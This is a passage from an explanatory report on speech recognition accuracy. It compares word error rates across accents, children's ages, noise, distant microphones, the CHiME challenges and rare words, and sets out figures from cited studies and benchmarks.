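| Remove all the larger group's errors | 0% | 23% | 2.30% |

Halving the larger group's errors lowers the average by 27% but doesn't help the smaller group, whose share of all errors rises from 46% to 63%. In the last row, the average is 2.3%, the same as the leading score on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2026. If errors were independent, a speaker in the smaller group would still have about one 20-word sentence in 200 transcribed perfectly.

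The smaller a group's share of a test, the less its error rate affects the average. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of VoxPopuli, where accented English makes up 29 of the 1,800 transcribed hours. If the WER on a share that small rose from 3% to 23%, the overall figure would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

### Black and white speakers in the United States

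*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2020), the best-known test of this kind, compared how systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribed interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, matched by age and gender. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems did worse for Black speakers. The gap is 0.27 of a nine, and closing it would take about seven years at Switchboard's long-run rate of improvement. Microsoft had matched IBM's best human transcriber on Switchboard in 2017.

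Koenecke and colleagues then investigated which part of the systems was at fault. If a language model was trained on little African American English, it may give low probability to that dialect's grammar and vocabulary, causing the recognizer to output other words. That problem should mostly disappear when everyone says the same thing, but the gap was just as large for identical phrases spoken by Black and white people in the interviews. The researchers concluded that the main fault lay in the acoustic models, which were worse at matching Black speakers' pronunciation to the right words.

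A more recent comparison covers young children. Wetstone (2026), in *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids*, describes tests that the data science company DrivenData ran in mid-2025. One collection, called Cameron, has stories told by 40 children aged 3 to 5, and 20 of them spoke African American English. DrivenData tested a medium-sized version of Whisper, and KidWhisper, a version with extra training on children's speech:

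| Model | African American English | Other children | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 73% | 55% | 18 | 1.3 |
| KidWhisper | 66% | 49% | 17 | 1.3 |

The gap is close to the 16 percentage points of 2020, but the ratio is well below that year's 1.8. Neither comparison shows a trend, because preschoolers telling stories are much harder to transcribe than adults in interviews, and 20 children are a small sample. However, when error rates are high for every group, even a large gap in percentage points can be a modest relative difference.

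### Sixteen models released from 2021 to 2025

Metzger and colleagues tested whether accent gaps close on their own as developers train larger models on more speech. Their 16 models ranged from Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which they date to October 2021, to Meta's Omnilingual, from November 2025, and included three versions of Whisper, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen and Google's Chirp 3. The recordings came from four collections that none of the developers had used in their published tests, so the results are less likely than public leaderboard scores to reflect tuning to the test.

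| Collection | Speakers | Speech | Test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | 12 varieties of English | One passage that everyone reads | 1 |
| L2-Arctic | Native speakers of six other languages, four people each | Read sentences, and unscripted descriptions of a picture story | 2 |
| OpenSLR83 | Six regions of Britain and Ireland | Read sentences | 1 |
| ALLSSTAR | University students with about 20 language backgrounds | *The Little Prince*, the Declaration of Human Rights, and two lists of sentences from a hearing test | 4 |

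The control variety was mainstream US English, except in OpenSLR83, where it was standard southern British English. In each test set, Metzger and colleagues compared the control with the variety with the highest average WER. The results therefore show the gap for the variety that the models transcribed least accurately, which matters for dependability but is larger than the gap for a typical accent.

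Chance can raise a group's error rate, especially with so few speakers per accent, so choosing the worst group after seeing the scores tends to overstate how badly it does. ALLSSTAR has 102 non-native speakers, about five for each language background. The unscripted part of L2-Arctic had no mainstream speaker, so one of the researchers served as the only control, which is a poor basis for comparison.

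Averaged over all 16 models, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between US and Vietnamese-accented English in *The Little Prince*. Those averages include the weak models of 2021, but some of the latest models still had gaps of about 10 points on simple read sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech, while their error rates on mainstream US English were often close to zero.

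The researchers correlated each model's release date with the size of its gap and found that newer models had significantly smaller gaps on only two of the eight test sets. On read sentences in L2-Arctic the correlation was −0.60, but the model that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR83 the correlation was −0.75, but the gap grew again with each of the last few releases, and Omnilingual's was 9.2 points, the average for the whole period.

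With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about −0.5 to be statistically significant, so the gaps in the other six sets may have narrowed too slowly for the test to detect. The results are good evidence that the gaps did not close quickly or steadily, but weaker evidence that they did not close at all.

#### Absolute and relative gaps

Metzger and colleagues measured the gaps in percentage points. To see what that implies for relative progress, let the mainstream WER be m and the minority WER be k times as high. The gap in points is then

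gap = (k − 1) × m

If both groups' error rates fall by the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same while the gap in percentage points shrinks. Even the two significant declines in the gap therefore do not show that error rates fell proportionally faster for minority speakers.

If the gap in WER stays the same in points while mainstream errors fall, the relative gap grows. Suppose the mainstream WER falls from 6% to 3% and the minority WER falls from 16% to 13%, so the gap stays at 10 points. Mainstream speakers then get 50% fewer errors and minority speakers 19% fewer, and the ratio between their error rates rises from 2.7 to 4.3. At a mainstream WER of 2%, the same gap means minority speakers get six times as many errors, a difference of about 0.8 nines of reliability.

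#### Newer models that did worse

Metzger and colleagues argue that gaps persist because new models often lose accuracy on minority accents that earlier models handled better. For every pair of models in which the later one had the higher WER, they calculated the increase, and then they averaged these increases for each variety:

| Test set | Minority variety | Average increase, minority | Average increase, control |
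|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Hearing test, list 1 | Nkore (Uganda) | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Hearing test, list 2 | Nkore (Uganda) | 14.1 | 2.7 |

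The minority variety had the larger average increase in every set, and the difference was significant in all but OpenSLR83 and the Speech Accent Archive. Part of this is arithmetic, because if both groups' error rates rise by the same percentage, a group with three times the errors will have three times the increase in percentage points. That could explain the difference in a set like L2-Arctic, but on the hearing test lists the ratio is about five to one.

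The largest increase came with Meta's MMS, released in May 2023. Its WER for Nkore-accented speakers on the second hearing test list was 65 points higher than that of Whisper Large v2, released five months earlier. When a Vietnamese speaker in L2-Arctic read "without a doubt some of them have dinner engagements", Whisper got every word right, but MMS produced "wit dou a doubt some of them hapdiner engagements", which looks like a phonetic spelling with little correction toward real words.

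However, Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages. It was not a successor to Whisper, and users satisfied with Whisper could keep using it. Many of the other increases also come from comparing different organizations' models. The study shows that a later release date does not guarantee better results for these speakers. Measuring how fast the best available option improved would require tracking the lowest error rate to date for each accent, as the Switchboard record does for telephone calls.

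A strong English model could do worse than an older one on accented speech. Canary-Qwen had an average WER of about 5% on the Open ASR Leaderboard in 2025, but on the first hearing test list, its WER for Nkore-accented speech was 6.7 percentage points higher than that of the first large Whisper model, from 2022. Canary-Qwen transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty".

Such losses are easy to miss because developers seldom test for them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English benchmarks in the models' technical reports, and only 12 used a benchmark designed to include a range of accents. They compare benchmarks to the regression tests that programmers run to check that an update has not broken anything. MMS and OWSM, a university project to reproduce Whisper with open data, were not built to set records in English, but their developers still checked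 that accuracy on standard English had not fallen too much. Most developers made no similar check for other varieties of English.

### Accented English in 2026

Scripted sentences are easier than conversation, so the gaps on read speech may understate the trouble that people have in practice. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaSpeechBench*, collected recent YouTube videos of mostly spontaneous speech, with ten hours for each of six accents. A professional company transcribed them and reported an accuracy above 98%. Tu and colleagues then ran 15 systems:

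| Accent | Lowest WER of 15 systems | Whisper Large v3 | Google Chirp 3 | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 7.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 11.8% |
| Filipino | 10.8% | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Singaporean | 12.4% | 14.0% | 16.6% | 18.8% |
| Chinese | 13.0% | 17.3% | 16.8% | 18.7% |
| Japanese | 15.3% | 17.6% | 18.7% | 25.6% |
| Scottish | 23.7% | 27.2% | 31.3% | 36.4% |

Scribe v2 made 22% fewer errors than Whisper Large v3 on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026. In this test it made more errors than Whisper on every accent, by 8% to 49%. Some of the reversal could come from scoring, for example if Scribe transcribes repeated words that the annotators left out. But a buyer with Filipino or Scottish customers could easily choose the wrong product by relying on the leaderboard average.

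Recordings of Scottish speakers produced the highest WER for 12 of the 15 systems, even though English was the speakers' first language. Indian English produced the lowest WER for every system except Microsoft's Azure, for which it produced the highest, 33.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had a WER of 17.1% on Indian English and 66.1% on Chinese-accented English. A difference that large suggests a failure other than misrecognized words, such as output in the wrong language.

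Tu and colleagues conclude that substantial gaps remain between standard and accented English, but their accent test includes no standard English. Background noise and overlapping speech also raise error rates on YouTube videos, and the amount of each may differ between accents, so the Scottish result could reflect livelier recordings as well as the accent. The comparison between systems is more reliable because they all received the same audio. However, several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose systems had the lowest WER on all six accents.

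Public rankings are beginning to cover more varieties. In November 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard, whose private recordings had covered no African accents, added Egyptian and Nigerian English (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). Separate tests are necessary because strong results elsewhere may not carry over. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a benchmark of African-accented English, points out that existing benchmarks alone cannot show how well each system handles accents, because developers train their systems so differently.

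### Children's speech by age

Children have higher voices than adults, and their pronunciation is less stable. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes common patterns in young children's speech, such as "tup" for "cup", "nana" for "banana" and "pasketti" for "spaghetti".

In the mid-2025 tests that Wetstone describes, the WER was 13% to 17% for children in grades 3 to 5 and 70% to 76% for toddlers and preschoolers. The leading models of the time averaged 6% to 7% on the Open ASR Leaderboard, which consists mainly of adult speech. KidWhisper's training data included the collection that supplied the older children's recordings, so the 13% figure may understate the error rate on new recordings.

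Newer and larger models do better, but they still make more errors on children's speech than on older adults' speech. On GigaSpeechBench, the lowest WER for English was 17.9% for children and 13.5% for older adults, and 13 of the 14 systems tested on both groups made more errors on children's speech. In Chinese, where scorers count wrong characters instead of words, the lowest error rates were almost equal, at 9.3% for children and 9.1% for older adults.

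With money from the Gates Foundation, DrivenData gathered transcribed recordings of children and ran an open competition with more than 800 participants. It then retrained the winning designs on more data. One of the resulting models, pasketti-word, writes down the words a child said, and DrivenData trained it on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. It has roughly half the errors of the leading open alternatives. Another, pasketti-phonetic, writes down the individual speech sounds, including mispronunciations, and DrivenData compared it with a general model called PhoneticXeus. All the figures below come from held-out recordings:

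| Age | Word errors, pasketti-word | Sound errors, PhoneticXeus | Sound errors, pasketti-phonetic | Sound errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% | 66% | 36% | 45% |
| 5–7 | 11% | 52% | 32% | 38% |
| 8–11 | 10% | 44% | 21% | 52% |
| 12 and over | 5% | 42% | 16% | 62% |

A 31% error rate is too high for most uses that depend on the exact words, such as checking whether a child read a sentence correctly. The same model makes about a third as many errors on children only a few years older. The recordings of the oldest group are mostly of individual speech sounds, so the 5% is not a typical figure for teenagers. Whisper did poorly on these recordings, while a model trained on similar material would have an advantage.

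### Missing data and harder speech

These gaps have two main explanations. Developers may have trained their models on too little speech from the groups with high error rates, or the speech itself may be harder to recognize. More recordings should close the gap if missing data is the cause, but some of it will remain even with plenty of data if the speech is harder to recognize.

When one system transcribes a recording much better than another, the difficulty of the speech cannot explain the difference. Whisper Large v2 beat MMS by 65 points on Nkore-accented sentences, so most of the words MMS got wrong could be recognised from the audio. On new recordings of Xiang, a Chinese dialect group centred on Hunan province, Tu and colleagues measured a character error rate of 60.6% for Whisper Large v3 and 19.9% for Alibaba's FunASR-Realtime. On Jin, from northern China, the rates were 53.8% and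 22.8%. Alibaba probably had far more dialect speech to train on, though its model also differs from Whisper in other ways.

Public data is scarce for many varieties. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* describes a collection of roughly 200 hours of read speech from more than 100 African accents, an average of less than two hours per accent. IBM and Microsoft had about 2,000 hours of American telephone speech for their Switchboard systems. Duration alone is a poor guide to coverage, since another thousand hours of mainstream speech would do little to help someone with an Nkore accent.

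Adding recordings of speakers who are rare in a model's training data seems to help much more than adding recordings of familiar kinds of speakers. DrivenData roughly halved the errors on child speech with 372 hours of recordings, while in the Switchboard experiments nearly seven times as much telephone speech removed only 14% of errors.

The training data accounts for only part of the improvement. DrivenData started from Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, while the two alternatives it tested, Whisper and KidWhisper, are built on an older, weaker model. Without special training, Qwen3-ASR had 14% fewer errors than Whisper Large v3 on the children's English in GigaSpeechBench. If the starting model gave a similar advantage here, the child recordings and the competition's other techniques removed about 42% of the remaining errors.

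Training on more speech from one group may do little to close a gap within that group. Training KidWhisper on child speech removed about 10% of the errors for children who spoke African American English and 11% for the other children in the Cameron collection, so the ratio between the two error rates hardly changed. Closing that gap probably requires recordings of children who speak the dialect.

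It is harder to tell how much of the error at ages 3 and 4 comes from the speech itself. The drop from 31% to 11% at ages 5 to 7 could mean that preschoolers' speech is intrinsically difficult to recognize, but it could also appear if the training data included fewer preschoolers. The phonetic results are slight evidence against a fixed limit on accuracy for the youngest group, because specialized training removed 45% of their sound errors, a larger share than for children aged 5 to 7.

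Some errors will remain because the sound alone does not determine the word. A child who says "tup" may mean "cup" or may be making up a word, and a listener can't tell which without seeing the child or knowing the conversation. People also find unfamiliar speech harder, as Lippmann's comparison of American and Dutch listeners showed. A useful next test would have several adults independently transcribe the same preschool recordings. DrivenData cites a WER of 8% to 10% for professional transcribers, but that range comes from adult speech. If careful listeners scored 10% on the recordings of 3- and 4-year-olds, better systems could avoid about two thirds of the model's errors. If they scored 25%, better systems could avoid only about a fifth.

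## Tests with noise, distant microphones and rare words

A system's error rate depends on the room, the microphone and the vocabulary as well as on the speaker. The paper that introduced OpenAI's Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), showed how much. OpenAI compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model from Facebook, that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech's own audiobook recordings. Both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test. OpenAI then ran them on 13 other test sets, without training Whisper on data from any of those collections. Here are the results for the clean test and eight of the others:

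| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech "clean" | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| LibriSpeech "other" | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16% |
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences | 7.7% | 3.9% | 49% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% | 62% |
| European Parliament (VoxPopuli) | 17.9% | 7.3% | 59% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% | 51% |
| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% | 49% |
| Office meetings (AMI), headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% | 54% |
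| Office meetings (AMI), one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% | 46% |
| Average of the 13 other sets | 29.3% | 12.8% | 55% |

The averages differ by 0.36 of a nine, although the two models had the same error rate on the clean test. Whisper's own error rates vary even more, from 2.7% to 36.4%. That range of 1.1 nines is larger than the field's gain on Switchboard in 26 years.

### Why one score does not fix the others

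A WER is an average over one kind of recording, so it is weak evidence of how a model handles other kinds. LibriSpeech's clean test has single readers, little noise and the prose of old novels. A network trained on similar clips can rely on those features, for instance by favoring literary phrasing. This lowers its error rate on the test but may raise it on telephone calls. Two networks that rely on different features can both score 2.7% on the test and differ only when tested on other kinds of recordings.

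OpenAI explained why "superhuman" models were still worse than people in ordinary use by pointing to a difference in practice. Most models had trained on thousands of recordings from the same collection as the test. People usually take the test without such training, so their scores reflect how well they cope with unfamiliar speech. In 2015 Baidu's "Deep Speech 2" reported a WER of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clean test, against 5.8% for people, and suggested that little room for improvement remained. By 2021 the best score was 1.4%. At that rate, errors fall tenfold in about ten years, compared with 26 years on Switchboard. Yet models that matched a human transcriber on LibriSpeech still made roughly twice as many errors as that person on other collections.

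The smallest Whisper model had a WER of 6.7% on the clean test, but on other recordings it was about as accurate as the best model trained on LibriSpeech.

Two features of the experiment favored Whisper. OpenAI developed its text normalizer by looking for places where scoring had penalized Whisper unfairly, and it warned that the normalizer might suit Whisper's transcription style. The wav2vec model also ran without a language model. These advantages may have widened the gap between the models, but they don't explain why each model's scores vary so much.

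Whisper's main advantage was probably the variety of its training data. *OLMoASR* (2025) cites OWSM, a university project that tried to reproduce Whisper from academic collections, as evidence that the mix of recordings is central to robustness and that better designs do not make up for a poor mix. But training on data similar to the test still helps. Whisper's error rate on Switchboard was 13.8%, about three times that of IBM's 2021 system, which had trained on the same kind of calls.

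OpenAI also added noise to the clean recordings, which changes the sound while keeping the words and speakers the same. Engineers measure noise with the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log10(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise, many of the 14 comparison models, all trained on LibriSpeech, made fewer errors than Whisper. With pub noise and a ratio below 10 dB, Whisper made fewer errors than all of them. A buyer who chose the best model from the quiet results would therefore have picked a worse system than Whisper for use in a restaurant.

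### Distance, echo and overlapping voices

A microphone in a room records the sum of everything that reaches it. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the voices, the recording x is

x(t) = (h₁ ∗ s₁)(t) + (h₂ ∗ s₂)(t) + … + n(t)

where n is background noise and each h describes what the room does to a voice between the mouth and the microphone. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here means adding up the direct sound and all its delayed echoes. The recognizer receives only x and has to work out the words in each voice.

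Each doubling of the distance between speaker and microphone cuts the power of the direct sound to about a quarter, or by 6 dB, while the echoes and the background noise stay about as loud. Moving a microphone from 25 centimeters to two meters away doubles the distance three times. A voice that was 28 dB above the noise is then only 10 dB above it, which is about the level at which the LibriSpeech models fell behind Whisper.

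Echoes blur one sound into the next. The reflections of a loud vowel are still arriving when the speaker reaches a quiet consonant, which may be the only difference between two words. Overlapping speech is even harder to recognize because a second voice has the same range of frequencies and the same rhythm as the first, while a steady hum is different enough from a voice to be fairly easy to filter out. Even a recognizer that detects both voices has to select whose words to transcribe, and one that produces a single stream of text may drop one speaker or mix the two.

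When OpenAI tested Whisper on recordings of the AMI meetings, its WER was 16.9% with headset microphones and 36.4% with a single distant microphone. This is a loss of a third of a nine of reliability, where each nine is a tenfold reduction in the error rate.

### The CHiME challenges

The CHiME challenges, short for computational hearing in multisource environments, have tested these conditions since 2011. Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, trace how the organizers kept making the task harder:

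| Rounds | Years | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| CHiME-1 and 2 | 2011, 2013 | One speaker at home, partly artificial |
| CHiME-3 and 4 | Mid-2010s | One person reading, several microphones, more kinds of noise |
| CHiME-5 and 6 | 2018, 2020 | Real dinner parties with distant microphones |
| CHiME-7 and 8 | 2023, 2024 | Dinner parties and interviews, with office meetings added in 2024 |
| CHiME-9 | 2026 | Several conversations in one room, with video |

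The recordings changed too much for us to calculate years per nine from the winning scores. The scores still show how far the best systems were from reliable transcription in each setting.

The main contest in CHiME-7 and 8 required one system to handle every setting and used a stricter measure than ordinary WER. Scorers match the system's speaker labels to the real speakers in whichever way gives the lowest error rate, then count a word as correct only if the system assigns it to the right speaker at about the right time. The best systems still had error rates above 30% on the CHiME-6 dinner parties, even though almost every team combined the output of several recognizers. On short office meetings, the best rate was about 11%. These systems date from 2023 and 2024, two or more years after IBM reached 4.3% on Switchboard.

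Much of the difficulty in transcribing meetings comes before recognition. A system has to work out how many people are present and when each one speaks, a step called diarization, before it can isolate each voice and transcribe it. If it counts three people instead of four, the later steps lose one person's words or assign them to someone else. When the CHiME-7 organizers supplied the correct speaking times, error rates on the dinner-party recordings fell noticeably. Many popular benchmarks don't test diarization because their audio is already cut into utterances.

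Tuning a system for one kind of gathering often made it worse at another. The STCON team had the best CHiME-7 result on dinner parties, but its system counted too many speakers in two-person interviews. When the organizers adjusted their example systems for office meetings in CHiME-8, those systems miscounted speakers more often in other settings. STCON and NTT then built systems that handled all four settings well. Customers cannot assume that a system will do so without testing it, since they could not have detected STCON's errors in interviews from its dinner-party score.

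All the teams in the main contest isolated voices with guided source separation, an older signal-processing technique that newer methods had not replaced. It combines recordings from several microphones to bring out one person's voice, using an estimate of when that person is talking. *Cross-Talk Speech Reduction, by Separation, for Separation* (2026) still describes it as the most successful separation method on the CHiME-6 recordings.

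How much these errors matter depends on the use. Cornell and colleagues had language models summarize the office meetings, and some transcripts with error rates above 50% led to summaries roughly as good as those from the best systems' transcripts. A language model can often work out the topic from a damaged transcript, which helps a reader who wants the gist of a meeting but not one who needs to know exactly what a colleague agreed to.

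#### The 2026 round

In one CHiME-9 task, up to eight people in a room held as many as four conversations at once, and speech overlapped more than 90% of the time. Systems received sound and 360-degree video, and had to transcribe each person and work out who was talking with whom. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (2025), which introduced the task, reports that simple systems using only sound had error rates above 100%, and that adding video improved the results by 50%.

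*BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge* (Klement, Polok and colleagues, 2026) reports a WER of 33.7% on the development recordings, compared with 49.9% for the organizers' example system. The BUT system came second on the final test, 0.16 points behind the winner. The best lip-reading recognizers have error rates of 0.9% and 1.5% on standard collections of talking faces, so the 33.7% on the challenge's cocktail-party recordings is more than 20 times as high.

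Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The USTC-NERCSLIP Systems for the CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge*, reached a WER of 31.4% on the development recordings by combining many versions of their system. Both teams found that the reference transcripts for three speakers did not match the recordings. Excluding those speakers lowered Jiang and colleagues' WER to 29.4%, a larger drop than any of their last few improvements had produced.

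The improvements were mostly modest. Jiang and colleagues removed 7% of errors by detecting more accurately who was speaking, and another 1% by isolating each voice before recognition. Several popular methods for isolating voices made the transcripts worse. Klement and colleagues cut errors by 12% by first training on 1,500 hours of artificially mixed speech. When trained only on the artificial mixtures and old meeting recordings, their model had a WER of 37.9%, about the same as one trained only on the real CHiME-9 recordings. Artificial mixtures may therefore be a practical substitute when real recordings are scarce, though neither result is close to dependable.

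### Forty systems under four conditions

CHiME entrants build systems for the contest, while most people use a general product. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, tested 40 general systems from 16 organizations on recordings that Hume, their employer, keeps private. The last column gives error rates for the ten systems with the best averages:

| Dataset | Size | Error rates of the top ten |
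|---|---|---|
| Accents | 230 clips, about 1 hour | 4.4%–7.0% for native speakers, 6.6%–13.0% for second-language speakers |
| Emotions | 620 clips, about 50 minutes | 7.7%–11.8% for sad, bored or anxious speech |
| Background audio | 460 clips, about 40 minutes | 2.6%–4.0% with music, 12.5%–19.5% with noise |
| Conversation | 14,142 segments, 15.4 hours | 6.5%–8.8% |

Noise caused many more errors than music. The median system had a WER of 4.8% with music and 20.5% with noise, a gap of 0.6 of a nine. Closing that gap would take roughly 6 to 16 years at the longer-run rates of progress in earlier sections, which were about 10 to 26 years per nine. One system, CrisperWhisper, had a WER of 7.3% with music and 57.2% with noise. Ayllon and colleagues attribute the difference to babble, since the noise clips include crowds and restaurants, and a background voice resembles the voice that the system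 should transcribe. The music was mostly instrumental.

Tone of voice had a smaller effect. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had a WER of 7.8% on excited, amused or laughing speech and 4.2% on angry or frightened speech, and all of the top ten systems showed the same pattern. Ayllon and colleagues suggest that training data contains too little happy speech. Laughter, unlike anger, also interrupts words, so more data might not remove the whole difference.

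The conversations had surprisingly low error rates, given the results at CHiME. They took place between two people on a platform that records two channels, so the systems probably had much less work to do in separating the voices. Casual speech seems much easier to recognize when it isn't recorded across a noisy room. Results still varied widely, with a median error rate of 9.6% and a worst of 31.5%.

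Scribe v2 had the lowest average WER, 6.7%. It had also led the Artificial Analysis index in February 2026, where its WER was 2.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR was the best open model at 7.4%. Cohere's model, which led the Open ASR Leaderboard in March, had a higher average than both. It had copied more of the mistakes in VoxPopuli's references than Qwen3-ASR had, so benchmark optimization may explain some of the change in order.

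The ranking of the systems also changed between conditions. Scribe led on accents, emotions and background audio, but Qwen3-ASR led on conversation with a word error rate of 6.5%, followed by Google's Chirp 3 with 7.1% and Scribe with 7.3%. The best system can also differ between two tests of accented speech. Scribe came first on accents here but made more errors than Whisper on every accent in Tu and colleagues' YouTube recordings.

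Because the recordings are private, developers are unlikely to have tuned their systems to the test, but it has other weaknesses. The average gives 40 minutes of background audio the same weight as 15 hours of conversation. Human reviewers produced the reference transcripts by correcting a model's output, and they may have missed some plausible mistakes. That would favor systems that make the same mistakes. At least three people reviewed each clip, which should limit the problem.

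### Rare words

Recognizers have particular trouble with names and technical terms because they learn a word's sound and spelling from examples. Their training data may contain "Monday" many thousands of times but have no examples of a given surname.

When OpenAI compared languages, it found that Whisper's WER halved for every sixteenfold increase in a language's training data. At that rate, cutting errors tenfold takes about 10,000 times as much data. The comparison was between languages rather than words, and languages differ in other ways besides the amount of data, but the result suggests that collecting more speech alone is a slow way to fix errors on rare terms.

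The language model adds to the problem. When a classic recognizer chooses between a rare name and a common word that sounds similar, the odds are

P(name | A) / P(word | A) = [P(A | name) / P(A | word)] × [P(name) / P(word)]

If the language model gives the common word 1,000 times the probability of the name, the system will write the name only if the name fits the recording more than 1,000 times better than the common word does. Newer networks may have no separate language model, but they learn a similar preference from their training transcripts. This preference usually helps, because most unclear words are common ones.

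Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, measured the effect in October 2026. Developers of synthetic voices often check them with a speech recognizer, and the researchers wanted to know how many of the apparent mistakes were the recognizer's own. They ran three recognizers on human recordings of 500 LibriSpeech sentences and counted the reference words that each one missed. The main one was a version of OWSM:

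| How often the word occurs in English | Words tested | OWSM missed | All three missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once per 32,000 words | 7,930 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Once per 32,000 to 320,000 | 1,319 | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Once per 320,000 to 3.2 million | 783 | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| Less than once per 3.2 million | 380 | 32.9% | 21.6% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 1.3 nines. If errors were independent, OWSM would transcribe every word of a 20-word sentence of common words correctly 74% of the time. Replacing one of those words with a very rare one would lower that to 50%.

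The other two recognizers missed similar shares of the very rare words, 31.8% for a version of Whisper and 30.3% for wav2vec 2.0. The wav2vec model had no language model, so a preference for common words cannot fully explain the errors. A system that spells words from their sound can also fail on a word like "Phoebe". All three recognizers got it right in a human recording, but two wrote "fuby" when a synthetic voice said it.

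The sample of very rare words is small, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. In a second collection, with more names and numbers, OWSM missed 66.7% of the very rare words, but there were only 60 of them. The researchers also picked 200 of the LibriSpeech sentences for their high share of rare words, so the overall mix is not typical. Some misses are only spelling differences, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy", which a human listener could not have told apart by ear either.

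For 54% of the words that OWSM missed, at least one of the other recognizers transcribed the word correctly, which suggests that the recordings were clear enough in those cases. But the table implies that the others recovered about two thirds of the missed common words and only one third of the very rare ones. Switching to another recognizer, or combining several, would therefore help least with the rarest words.

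### File paths and phone numbers

A voice command may depend on a string that has to be exactly right. Voice Code Bench, the workplace collection that joined the Open ASR Leaderboard in December 2026, has 300 clips that contain 1,482 such values, including command-line options, file paths and phone numbers. Zhong and Bezzam report how many survived in the transcripts of two models with nearly the same WER:

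| Model | WER | Values preserved | Values lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3 | About 10% | 87.3% | About 188 |
| Parakeet v3 (NVIDIA) | About 10% | 78.8% | About 314 |

Parakeet lost about two thirds more values than Whisper. Clips contain about five values on average, so if losses were independent, Whisper would preserve every value in about half the clips and Parakeet in about three in ten. The true shares are probably higher because errors tend to cluster, but a person would still often need to check either model's output.

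The scoring is also lenient. A language model judges whether a reader could recover each value from the transcript, and it accepts an option spelled out in words if the meaning is unambiguous. A program that needs the exact characters would fail on some values scored as preserved, unless another step converted them.

### Word lists and context

One remedy is to give the recognizer a list of likely words in advance, such as the names in a user's contacts or the drugs that a clinic prescribes. In a simple version, the system adds a bonus λ for every listed word in a candidate transcript W:

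score(W) = log P(W | A) + λ × (number of listed words in W)

In the example of the rare name, a bonus equal to the logarithm of 1,000 would exactly cancel the language model's higher score for the common word. A list also supplies the spelling, which may not be clear from the sound alone.

The bonus also applies when nobody has said the name, so a system with "Reed" on its list might turn "please read the report" into "please Reed the report". A larger bonus recovers more names but causes more of these false matches, and a longer list contains more entries that sound like ordinary words.

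In the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, names made up 1.7% of the words, and Deepgram's system got 19% of them wrong. If a list of expected names fixed half of those errors, accuracy on names would rise from 81% to about 90%, but WER would fall by only 0.16 percentage points. One false match in every 600 or so ordinary words would cancel that gain. The user might still prefer the list, so developers need to measure both accuracy on the listed words and false matches on everything else.

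The other remedy is a decoder that makes more use of context, usually with a large language model. On the CHiME-9 recordings, Jiang and colleagues compared decoders on top of the same type of audio-visual network. A decoder trained from scratch had a WER of 36.5% to 36.7%. Using a language model with 7 billion parameters lowered the WER to 35.6%, or about 3% fewer errors, and a model twice as large did no better.

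Results from earlier CHiME rounds are similarly mixed. STCON used a large language model to choose between candidate transcripts based on the surrounding utterances, and this lowered its average error rate by only 0.5 points. Its recognizer already included three smaller language models, which had probably fixed most of the errors that context could fix. Another team, IACAS-Thinkit, reported a significant gain from a model that used neighboring utterances. Cornell and colleagues conclude that the value of this extra step is debatable when the recognizer is already strong, especially since it takes a lot of computing power.

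Ayllon and colleagues are more positive. They found that systems with a built-in language model, such as Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, did especially well on conversation. They suggest that context helps these systems handle false starts and self-corrections. But the systems also differ from the others in training data and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context.

A decoder that relies on context may write what a speaker would be expected to say instead of what was said, and accuracy scores don't always reveal these errors. During Whisper's development, the model often added a plausible but wrong name for the speaker because many of its training transcripts included speakers' names. OpenAI corrected this by briefly training the model on transcripts without them.

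Context also helps little with the values in Voice Code Bench. The words before a phone number show that digits will follow, but not which digits. A list can supply an existing contact's number, but the recognizer has to identify every digit of a new number correctly from the audio.

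## Speech recognition in use

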